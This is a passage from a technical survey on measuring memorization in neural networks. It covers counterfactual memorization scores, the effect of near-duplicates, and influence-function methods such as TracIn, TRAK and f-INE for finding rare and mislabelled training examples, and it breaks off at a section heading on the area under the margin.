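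A training image's influence on test images can also help separate rare examples from wrong labels, which the memorization score alone cannot do. A rare photograph of a bee should help the network recognize a similar bee in the test set, whereas a wrong label should help with almost nothing. But a lack of influence doesn't show that a label is wrong, because the test set may not contain a similar image.

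On CIFAR-100, two independent sets of 2,000 networks gave nearly identical memorization estimates, and other network designs with similar accuracy gave similar estimates. The pairs were less consistent, with about 82% of those found in one set also appearing in the other. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) found similar effects in three language tasks using a gradient-based estimate of the score. Removing the most memorized texts hurt accuracy more than removing random ones.

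Feldman and Zhang also tried training one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. With this method, only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, including those left out of the subsets, and had placed the memorized ones close to others with the same label. A new last layer could then classify them without training on them.

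This agrees with what Gu and colleagues saw in ResNet-18 networks. It also strengthens the suspicion that searching the last hidden layer for isolated activation patterns would miss many memorized images.

### Counterfactual memorization of text

A language model doesn't assign a single label to a document, so the score needs another measure of success. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used the fraction of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. A document's counterfactual memorization is the average accuracy on that document of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it.

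The experiment used 400 models for each of three collections, RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300.

On RealNews, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score must have been around 0.165. A score of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable here, although it means the models predicted an extra fifth of the document's tokens correctly. About 85% of RealNews documents never scored above 0.2 during training, and only 0.5% never scored above 0.1. Accuracy on new text peaked around epoch 5, but the models trained for much longer, and the scores kept growing with more epochs.

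Most of the highest-scoring texts had an unusual form. A report in all capital letters scored 0.65, and a soup recipe with an ingredient list scored 0.58. Tables and multilingual pages also scored high. Ordinary news reports of particular events came next, with one story about a student's suspension scoring 0.28. Texts written from a template, such as a series of stock option notices in which little changed except the company's name and the prices, scored lowest, at about 0.04.

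Unlike most image classifiers, the language models did not fit all their training data. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, had low scores because the models could not predict them even after training on them. A low score can therefore mean either that a document was easy to predict without training on it or that no model learned it. Looking at the two average accuracies separately, instead of only at their difference, distinguishes these cases.

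Counterfactual influence applies the same comparison to a second text. Most documents held out for validation received almost no influence from any single training document. The exceptions usually had one or a few strong sources:

- In one pair, the two texts were identical and came from the same web address, apart from "http" in one and "https" in the other. The training copy's influence on the held-out copy was 0.378, the same as its memorization score.
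- In another, two websites had published almost the same agency report about Pope Benedict XVI, and the influence was 0.121.
- Two reports of one ice hockey game, with slightly different wording, had an influence of 0.067.
- Two articles about a turkey recall, one much more detailed than the other, had an influence of 0.036.

Zhang and colleagues could see no relationship between a training document and a validation text when the influence score was below 0.02. High memorization was generally necessary for high influence, but not sufficient. The largest influence a document had on any validation text dropped sharply for memorization scores above 0.4. Many of these documents were probably low-quality text that the models could predict only by memorizing it, and that did not help them predict other documents.

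Zhang and colleagues also measured influence on 24,576 articles written by Grover, a larger model trained on RealNews. The strongest influences were only about half as large as those on validation texts, but they had examined only part of Grover's training data and could have missed the documents that influenced it most.

### Near-duplicates hide one another

Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate in the training set. Among these, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. They designed the measure this way so that it would ignore common phrases and templates. If one copy were enough to learn the text, and each model trained on a random quarter of the data, a document with ten near-duplicates would keep only about 6% (0.75¹⁰) of the score it would have without them.

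Comparing models trained with and without an example can miss privacy risks. A model may recite a text word for word because the training set contains several versions of it, even though removing any one version would change very little.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 records. Each record was a question with an answer. 1,000 of the records were unique, and the other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with its original answer and with four variants that each had one token replaced at random. For every record, they measured how much training on each of the 1,500 records reduced the model's loss on it. A record's effect on the loss on itself, called its self-influence, is the memorization score with loss in place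 of accuracy.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Having near-duplicates cut a record's self-influence to about a third, but the models reproduced the answers in those records about five times as well as the answers in unique records. A detector that ranked records by self-influence would put the unique records first and miss many of the records a model was most likely to reveal.

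The ratio in the last row of the table separates the two groups better than self-influence does. For a unique record, the record's own influence dominates, whereas for a record with near-duplicates, several influences are almost equally strong. The groups' averages are about nine within-group standard deviations apart for the ratio and only about four for self-influence. A low ratio doesn't mean that the model hasn't memorized a record, because the ratio shows whether the record is unique in the training set.

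Meeus and colleagues confirmed the pattern on real images, using 1,000 networks trained on parts of a 20,000-image sample from CIFAR-10. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image's influence on it was 0.6681. The two images were near-duplicates, and the next five images they checked also had near-duplicates.

### Estimates with fewer models

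Training hundreds of versions is infeasible for most language models in use. Several 2026 papers use fewer, but their estimates are less precise or measure something different.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used 25 reward models. These models predict which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Each comparison between two replies was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. Five models are very few for estimating the second half of the score, which comes from models trained without the comparison, although averaging the models' predicted probabilities is less noisy than counting right and wrong answers. A few comparisons had negative scores, which Verhoeven and colleagues attribute to noise.

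Verhoeven and colleagues therefore looked for patterns across tens of thousands of comparisons. They found, among other things, that the reward models memorized many easy cases, in which the person had strongly preferred one reply. The researchers consider this a waste of capacity, since a good model should generalize to easy comparisons and memorize only difficult ones.

They left out all of a person's comparisons together to keep that person's tastes from leaking between the two groups of data. This is sensible for testing generalization, but it means a high score can reflect the loss of everything the person contributed, not just one comparison.

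Two models are enough for an unbiased estimate. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split the training texts into random halves and train one model on each half with the same settings. For a text x in the first half, they compute

TRA(x) = average over its tokens of [log p₁(token) − log p₂(token)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to each token. Patterns found in both halves raise both probabilities and cancel out. What remains is mostly what the first model learned from its own texts. For texts in the second half, the models swap roles.

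The estimate is unbiased because each split gives one random half of the data that contains x and one that does not. Averaged over many splits and training runs, TRA therefore equals the counterfactual memorization of x for subsets of half the data, with success measured by log-probability.

A single pair of networks gives a noisy result, however. Suppose a classifier always fits its training examples, and the training set has 500 memorized examples with a score of 0.87 and 49,500 ordinary ones with a score of 0.1. Flagging every example that the first network gets right and the second gets wrong would catch about 435 of the memorized examples but also flag about 4,950 ordinary ones, so only 8% of the flags would be correct. With 100 networks, an ordinary example would almost never score above 0.5. TRA should do better than this single-pair test because log-probabilities carry more information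 than right-or-wrong answers, but its results still depend on the randomness of two training runs.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mostly use TRA to compare groups of texts, where such noise averages out. In one experiment, language models learned to give a job applicant's portal number from the applicant's file. In the easiest version, a simple rule linked the number to details in the file. Harder versions used the same files but a rule too complicated for the models to learn. The researchers then asked the models for the numbers without showing them the files. When training stopped at the lowest validation loss, models that had learned the simple rule had memorized almost none of the numbers, while the models in every unlearnable version had memorized more. These results average several memorization measures, including TRA. The experiment is close to a controlled test of Feldman's distinction,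 since the versions differed only in whether other examples could help with the answer.

Across 35 training configurations, the average TRA on the secret tokens rose from 0.84 at the lowest validation loss to 4.03 after further training. In terms of probability, a model's advantage on each token grew from a factor of about 2.3 to about 56.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, need only one model and no retraining. They split a training text into a prefix p and a continuation s. They then check two things:

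- P(s | p), the probability that the model continues p with s, is above a chosen threshold.
- P(s | p) is much larger than P(s), the average probability of s after thousands of other prefixes drawn from the training data.

For example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" but also assign that name a fairly high probability after many other prefixes. The ratio is then low, so the completion does not count as memorized.

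On 50 Wikipedia texts, the logarithm of the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which Tiwari and colleagues estimated by retraining without each text in turn. When they applied the test to LLaMA and OPT, two families of language models, between 55 and 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion counted as memorized had common continuations. Even among sequences that appeared only once in the training data, around 40% had common continuations.

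This test compares prefixes, while counterfactual memorization compares training sets, and their results can disagree. Suppose an unusual legal notice is copied onto a thousand websites. Its second half is likely after its first half and unlikely after anything else, so the test would classify it as memorized. Its counterfactual memorization would be close to zero, because removing one copy would leave 999. The test is more useful for assessing what a model might recite, but it doesn't show that any single document was responsible.

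### An average over runs and a single partition

The memorization score is a property of a training procedure and a dataset, whereas a partition into linear regions is a property of one trained network. In the worked case with a score of 0.87, two of the 70 networks that trained on the image still got it wrong, and three of the 30 others got it right. The score suggests that a network that trained on the image and labels it correctly probably needed the image to do so, but there is roughly a one in ten chance that it would have been right without it.

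Individual networks can differ a lot. Some evidence comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether an example was in a model's training set. The LiRA attack compares the model's behaviour on the example with that of other models trained with and without it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) applied it to networks that differed only in their random seed, using thresholds strict enough to avoid any false alarms. Of the examples flagged in at least one of two runs, about 50% were flagged in both. With twelve runs, the overlap was below 7.6%.

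Language models show similar variation. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) measured how often the attack correctly recognizes each training text. These rates had an average standard deviation of 0.143, enough for the attack's decision on many texts to change with the random seed. Being easy to detect is not the same as being memorized, and strict thresholds exaggerate small differences. Still, a ranking from one network's partition could well change on the next run, even if the average memorization scores stayed the same.

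A fair comparison would therefore compare the partition in networks trained with and without the image, as was done for the prediction. For the 100 networks from the worked case, one could calculate the share in which the image is alone in its linear region, separately for the 70 that trained on it and the 30 that did not. (In the 30, the image counts as alone if no training example shares its activation pattern.) He and colleagues found that in sufficiently wide networks, nearly every test image was in a different region from all the other test images, so both shares would probably be close to 100%. The difference between them would then be near zero, however strongly the networks had memorized the label.

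The outcome is different for decision regions, and it follows from the definition of the score. The image lies in a region with its training label in 68 of the 70 networks trained with it and in only 3 of the 30 trained without it. The difference between these shares is the memorization score. Training on an example could also change the local complexity and the distance to the nearest boundary, but it doesn't have to. Feldman and Zhang have published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so a first test of these measures would require a few dozen new networks rather than thousands. One could average each geometric measure over these networks for every image and see whether it still varies with the published score among images that look equally unusual.

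## Influence functions and self-influence

Training hundreds of networks to measure one example's effect is too expensive for most people. An influence function estimates that effect from a single trained network. The method calculates how the network's weights would change if the example counted slightly more in the loss, then extrapolates from that small change to removing the example. Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

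### The formula

Suppose training has found weights that minimize the total loss over all training examples. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the formula in a few steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples' losses add up to zero.
2. Let one example z count 1 + ε times instead of once. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the gradients must add up to zero at the new minimum too.
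3. For a small move, the old sum of gradients changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The extra share of z contributes εg, where g is the gradient of z's loss.
4. Therefore HΔ + εg = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.

The influence of z on the weights is the rate −H⁻¹g. Removing z means setting ε to −1, so the estimated change in the weights is H⁻¹g. (Many authors average the losses instead of adding them, which only introduces a factor of n.) Removing z changes the loss on another example, with gradient g′, by about g′ᵀH⁻¹g. If this value is positive, training on z lowered the loss on that example, and if it is negative, training on z raised it.

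The self-influence of z is the same quantity with z in both places, gᵀH⁻¹g. It estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were missing from the training set, so it serves as a proxy for the memorization score and takes less compute to calculate.

An example's self-influence is larger when its gradient is large, which means that training on the example would still change the weights substantially. It also depends on the gradient's direction. The loss curves steeply in directions where many examples constrain the weights, and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ shrinks the gradient's components in those directions. It enlarges the components in directions where few other examples constrain the weights.

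A deer labelled "horse" should have high self-influence for two reasons. First, training on the other deer pushes the weights the opposite way, which makes the label hard to fit and keeps the gradient large. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the gradients of mislabelled examples as unusually large and opposite in direction to those of normal data. Second, to fit the label, the network must rely on features that distinguish this photograph from the other deer, and few other examples constrain how it uses those features.

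A rare example with a correct label also has an unusual gradient direction, so it may score high too. When Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the unaltered MNIST training set by self-influence, they judged 16 of the top 20 digits to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including 3s that looked more like cursive 8s. Someone reviewing labels would want to see these digits, but the label "3" is still correct for a badly written 3.

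### An example that can be solved exactly

Ridge regression fits a linear function, and it is simple enough to compare the estimate with the truth. It minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The residual r of an example is its label minus the model's prediction. Its leverage is h = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, where x is the example's input and the rows of X are the training inputs. Leverage is how far the prediction at x moves when the example's label moves by one unit.

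Let λ be 0.1, and take an example with label 1 whose input has length 1 and is at right angles to every other input. The weight in that input's direction minimizes (1 − w)² + 0.1w², so it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The leverage h is also 0.91, and the residual r is 0.09. If we remove the example, only the penalty acts on this weight, so the weight falls to zero and the prediction drops by 0.91. The influence function estimates the drop as h times r, which is 0.083, one eleventh of the true drop.

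The estimate is too small because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed, although removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. In this direction the curvature is 1.1 with the example and 0.1 without it (leaving out a common factor of 2), so the estimate is too small by a factor of 11. For ridge regression in general, the exact change is hr/(1 − h), and this factor is 1/(1 − h).

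If there are ten identical copies of the example, each has a leverage of 1/10.1, or about 0.10, and the estimate is only about 10% too small. The last row of the table shows what happens if one of the ten copies has the wrong label.

| Example | Leverage | Residual | Estimated change in prediction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in its direction, label 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
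| One of ten copies, all with label 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00098 | 0.00109 |
| One of ten copies, with label −1 where the other nine have 1 | 0.10 | −1.79 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

In this model the approximation is worst for the most isolated examples, which are the ones a memorization detector is meant to find. The error can reverse a ranking. Removing the lone example changes the model's prediction on it more than four times as much as removing the mislabelled copy changes the prediction on that copy, but the estimates rank the mislabelled copy higher.

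In ridge regression, self-influence is 2hr², which is 0.015 for the lone example and 0.64 for the mislabelled copy. Retraining without each example increases its loss by 0.99 and 0.74 respectively, so self-influence wrongly ranks the mislabelled copy far above the lone example. This may not matter to someone who only wants to find labelling errors. However, the linear model can't fit the wrong label because nine identical inputs contradict it. A large network often can, because the similar inputs aren't quite identical, and the residual then becomes small.

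Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the correction 1/(1 − h) to each example. They tested it with logistic regression on image, text and audio data by removing 0.1 to 5% of the training set and refitting. The ordinary estimate was usually too small, while the corrected one was close to the actual change in nearly every case. The error grew with fewer examples per weight or weaker regularization, both typical of large networks. They also added wrongly labelled images, such as an automobile labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing each one would change the prediction for that same image. The ordinary influence function again underestimated the change.

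Influence estimates often rank examples correctly even when they are too small. If most examples have similar leverage, all the estimates are too small by a similar factor, so their order stays the same. A dataset with a few isolated examples among many typical ones doesn't meet this condition.

### Labels that the model fits perfectly

The problem gets worse as the fit improves. With λ = 0.001, the ridge model predicts the lone example's label almost exactly. The estimated change falls to about 0.001, but removing the example would still change the prediction by 0.999.

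Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) point out in *Integrated Influence* that an example with no fitting error has zero influence on everything, because its gradient is zero. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, an example's influence shrinks gradually as the fit improves. The gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, so it shrinks about a hundredfold as the probability of the training label rises from 0.9 to 0.999. If a network has memorized a wrong label with complete confidence, that example's self-influence is therefore small at the end of training. Mislabelled examples can still rank first if the network fits all the other labels even more closely.

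As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose starting from baseline labels that carry less information, changing them step by step to the real ones, and adding up the influence along the way. For an example's self-influence, the baseline label is the model's prediction after a small update that makes the model worse on that example.

Leverage doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the residual. Like the search for single-point regions, it measures isolation, but on a graded scale and relative to how the other examples constrain the weights. An image can be alone in its linear region and still have low leverage if images in neighbouring regions constrain the weights in nearly the same directions. Near-duplicates lower leverage, which fits Meeus and colleagues' finding that near-duplicates cut self-influence to about a third.

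### Cheaper versions

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian H has about 120 trillion entries, too many to store or invert in practice. Training also rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which makes H⁻¹ meaningless there. The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant c to its diagonal, a step called damping.

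Zhu and Cangelosi describe two ways to apply the inverse without writing out the matrix. LiSSA starts from r = v and repeats the update

r ← v + r − α(G + cI)r,

with a small step size α and a fresh random batch of data each time. Multiplied by α, the result approaches (G + cI)⁻¹v, but this can take thousands of steps. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It needs no repeated updates, and its error depends on how well this structure matches the real curvature.

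Another family of methods leaves out the inverse Hessian and follows the gradients through training. When the network takes a training step on example z with learning rate η, the loss on z′ falls by about η times the dot product of their gradients. TracIn adds this up over saved checkpoints of the network:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(z) · gₜ(z′).

When z is both the training and the test example, the TracIn score becomes the sum of z's squared gradient lengths across checkpoints. Some of these checkpoints come from before the network fitted the label, so a memorized example keeps a high score even if its gradient is almost zero at the end of training. TracIn weights every direction in parameter space equally, so a direction that many examples support counts as much as one that a single example controls.

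TRAK instead makes the matrix smaller. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P to get a much shorter list of numbers, φ = Pᵀg. As Li, Le and colleagues (2025) write it in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, the score is then

TRAK(z, z′) = φ(z′)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + cI)⁻¹φ(z),

where the rows of Φ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples. For z = z′ this is the leverage formula from ridge regression, with φ in place of the input x. The random projection loses some information, and it may blur a direction that only one example uses.

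### Ranking a training set by self-influence

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, start from the observation that TracIn and similar methods average over training and ignore how much the values vary. Their method treats influence as a statistical test. In every epoch, they measure how closely the gradient of the test example agrees with the gradients of a random batch that includes the training example in question, and with those of a batch that leaves it out. This gives two sets of numbers from a single training run. (A second, auxiliary network serves to subtract trends that both sets share.) If a test that separates the two sets has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the influence is

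μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They take the threshold that gives the largest μ. It corresponds to the distance between two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so zero means that the two sets can't be told apart.

To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues changed 20% of the MNIST labels at random, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, and ranked the training images by self-influence. They then measured recall, the share of the wrong labels found, at successive points down the ranking. f-INE and TracIn differed by only 0.05%. On average, f-INE did 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, f-INE was again level with TracIn, and it beat TRAK by 10.21% and influence functions by 14.04%. f-INE and TracIn both use gradients from throughout training, and one would expect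 such methods to do better if the final gradients of fitted examples carry little information.

Yang and colleagues got a different order with much less data. They took 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipped 10% of the labels, and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

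| | Influence function | TracIn | TRAK | Integrated Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | out of memory | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.736 |

Here TRAK did better than TracIn on both datasets. The drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 is much larger than the differences between the methods. In a training set of only 1,000 photographs, each one has few others like it, so correctly labelled photographs probably also have high self-influence.

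The approach can also work on larger datasets. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) tested Diff-In, another method that accumulates influence over training, on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence included over 88% of the wrong labels, about 12% more than with TracIn.

These tests count every detected wrong label as a success, whether or not the network had fitted it. Lim and colleagues observed that networks often fail to fit synthetic errors. An unfitted wrong label has a large gradient, so its self-influence score is high. The detection rates show that self-influence is good at finding wrong labels, but they may overstate how well it finds memorized ones.

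### Looking for examples that harm other predictions

Influence functions can also detect a wrong label by its effect on the loss for other images. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) kept only the 4s and 9s in MNIST, about 5,900 of each, and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then trained a network with three convolutional layers. Using only the diagonal of the Hessian, they calculated each training image's average influence on the loss for the test images that the network misclassified.

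At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the relabelled 9s and 0.40% of the other images. It flagged roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so about 96% of the flags were right. Jørgensen and colleagues summarize the method as detecting over 90% of the wrong labels with fewer than 1% false positives.

Jørgensen and colleagues repeated the experiment on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, using the task of recognizing fluid around the lungs. They changed 20% of the positive labels to negative, trained a ResNet-18, and computed the Hessian for the last layer only. The mislabelled X-rays again tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels, compared with all ten in a similar example from MNIST. Some of the other harmful X-rays contained odd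 patterns or artifacts, so they may have been rare examples. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the task well enough, or that the last layer was too crude a substitute for the whole network.

This approach works only if the errors affect some test images. A single deer labelled "horse" may not cause any wrong test predictions, in which case its self-influence could be high while its influence on the test set is close to zero.

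*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of this kind on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 images with 20% of the labels changed, and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images as a trusted set. Each method ranked the training images by how much they harmed the network's performance on the trusted set. The paper defines harm in three ways: a higher loss, a lower score for the correct class, or a smaller lead of the correct class over its strongest competitor. The table gives the share of wrong labels among the top 10% of each ranking. Random selection would give about 20%.

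| Method | Loss | Score of the correct class | Lead over the strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients in the final network | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 65% | 49% | 78% |

What was measured mattered as much as the method. TracIn was mediocre with the loss, the standard choice, but the best of all the methods with the score of the correct class. Switching from the loss to that score made the influence function worse. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of TracIn's ranking and retrained, test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points with the score of the correct class and by 1.06 points with the loss. Comparing how similar the images' internal representations were, without using the labels, was hardly better than chance.

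The choice matters even more for text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and some with explanations that belonged to other questions. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For finding wrong answers, measuring the effect on the answer scored 0.64 to 0.94, whereas measuring the loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. For finding mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better. Averaging over a whole response can hide the few words that are wrong.

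### Are influence functions reliable in deep networks?

The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum that moves smoothly when one example is given slightly less weight. A deep network's loss has many minima, and retraining can end in a different one for reasons unrelated to the example. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on datasets ranging from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on weight decay, how the Hessian was approximated and which test examples the researchers chose.

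Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, first checking influence functions where the loss has a single minimum. They concluded that the procedures for validating the estimates may cause the apparent fragility. For instance, if retraining reaches a different minimum each time, the supposed ground truth is also noisy.

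Bae and colleagues gave another reply in 2022. As Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, influence functions better match a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which approximates the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions on the other examples consistent. This quantity describes an adjustment to the existing network instead of a new training run, so it may be more relevant to how one particular network handles an example. But it also means that self-influence is not simply a way to estimate Feldman's score with less compute, since that score averages over new training runs.

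Li and colleagues generalize this point using logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, where the loss has one minimum and every quantity can be computed accurately. Removing an example and giving it more weight still produced different rankings, and the inverse-Hessian response was almost uncorrelated with the effect of a single gradient step. So two methods can disagree even when both are accurate. When they held the question fixed, the estimates got worse as the change to the example's weight grew, as the ridge example suggests.

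Finding wrong labels is also a weak test of the estimates' accuracy. A stricter test is to predict how a model's output will change when it is trained on random subsets of the data, then measure the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Zhu and Cangelosi report correlations of 0.50 for a small network on MNIST and 0.43 for a vision transformer on photographs of food. Yang and colleagues, with a different network and only 5,000 MNIST images, got about 0.10 for influence functions and 0.16 for their own method. Yet influence functions separated wrong labels from right ones quite well in their other MNIST experiment. Wrong labels apparently stand out enough for even a poor estimate of the effect of retraining to find them, but rare examples with correct labels do not.

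Influence scores also change with the random seed. Panda and colleagues trained a network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Existing methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. No single score can fully solve this problem. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains once would rather remove the first example, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best network would rather remove the second. f-INE reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. When Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B three times, its scores varied 64% less between runs than those of LESS, a version of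 TracIn for language models.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the calculation. LiSSA estimates the Hessian from random samples, and Koh and colleagues attribute much of its variance to this random sampling. When they instead chose samples according to the network's class scores on CIFAR-10, about 900 samples were enough to match the best result from random sampling, which took 1,300.

Many researchers use only the last layer's weights to save effort, which is especially risky when studying memorization. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer retraining showed that the earlier layers may already have moved memorized images close to others with the same label. Influence computed from the last layer should therefore miss many of these images, because their gradients there no longer point in a distinct direction. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* provides related evidence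 from an image generator. When gradients came from one group of weights at a time, the accuracy of the influence estimates varied greatly with the group's position in the network. The paper therefore learns how much importance to give each group. Its method starts from an existing method's ranking and adjusts the groups' importance to make the top examples stand out more, so an example that the original ranking misses entirely may stay hidden.

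## How mislabelled examples behave during training

A network usually takes longer to fit a wrong label than a right one, even if it eventually fits both perfectly. TracIn keeps a memorized example's score high by adding up gradients from before the network fitted its label. Simpler records of training, such as the loss on each example after every epoch, can also reveal memorized examples.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

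In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with random labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether the labels follow a pattern. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, the result challenged standard explanations of why networks do well on new data.

The order in which a network learns its examples is more informative. Arpit and colleagues found, also in 2017, that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit noise, and that they memorize noisy labels more readily in small datasets than in large ones. Du and colleagues' addition models also learned shared patterns before fitting noise. More recently, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* reports that networks tend to learn the least memorized examples early and the most memorized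 ones late.

### Why a wrong label pushes alone

The reason lies in how gradients add up. Take a network that separates deer from horses with a single score s, where positive means deer. With cross-entropy loss, each training example pushes the score towards its own label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network currently gives that label. If only the last layer is trained, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the score of an image x by

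Δs(x) = η Σᵢ yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) k(xᵢ, x).

Here yᵢ is +1 for the label "deer" and −1 for "horse", and k is the similarity of two images, measured by the dot product of their internal features.

Suppose there are 20 correctly labelled photographs of deer and a similar one labelled "horse". Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the others. There is also one unusual deer photograph, correctly labelled, with a similarity of 0 to everything else. At the start every p is 0.5, and the first step has these effects:

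| Image | Change in score, divided by η | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical deer, labelled "deer" | 8.6 | towards its label |
| Unusual deer, labelled "deer" | 0.5 | towards its label |
| Typical deer, labelled "horse" | 8.5 | away from its label |

The 20 similar photographs outweigh the single wrong label during training. The network does learn the unusual photograph, but slowly, because no similar examples reinforce or counteract its label.

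Once the network gives the typical deer's labels a probability of 0.99, each of those photographs pushes with a strength of only 0.01, and together they move the mislabelled photograph's score by 0.18 towards "deer". The mislabelled photograph's own push is now close to 1, so its score turns towards "horse". This also moves the other deer towards "horse", which increases their errors and strengthens their push towards "deer". The network can fit both the mislabelled photograph and the typical deer only by using the details that distinguish the mislabelled one, which takes time because those details account for only a tenth of its similarity with itself.

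*Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification* (2022) reports this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. The loss on labels that wrongly marked an object as absent rose slightly at first, peaked in the middle of training and then fell almost to zero. For most correct labels, the loss was highest in the first epoch.

### Five epochs of losses

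The made-up losses below illustrate the information available to a detector. There are two classes, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the training label, so the network predicts that label whenever the loss is below 0.69.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, correct label | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
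| Rare, correct label | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Mislabelled | 1.20 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

The rare and the mislabelled example have the same loss in the last epoch, so the finished network's predictions do not distinguish them. Their total losses over training differ by a factor of more than two. But the rare example's total is also far above the typical example's, and a detector with a threshold of 2 would flag both.

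### Area under the margin

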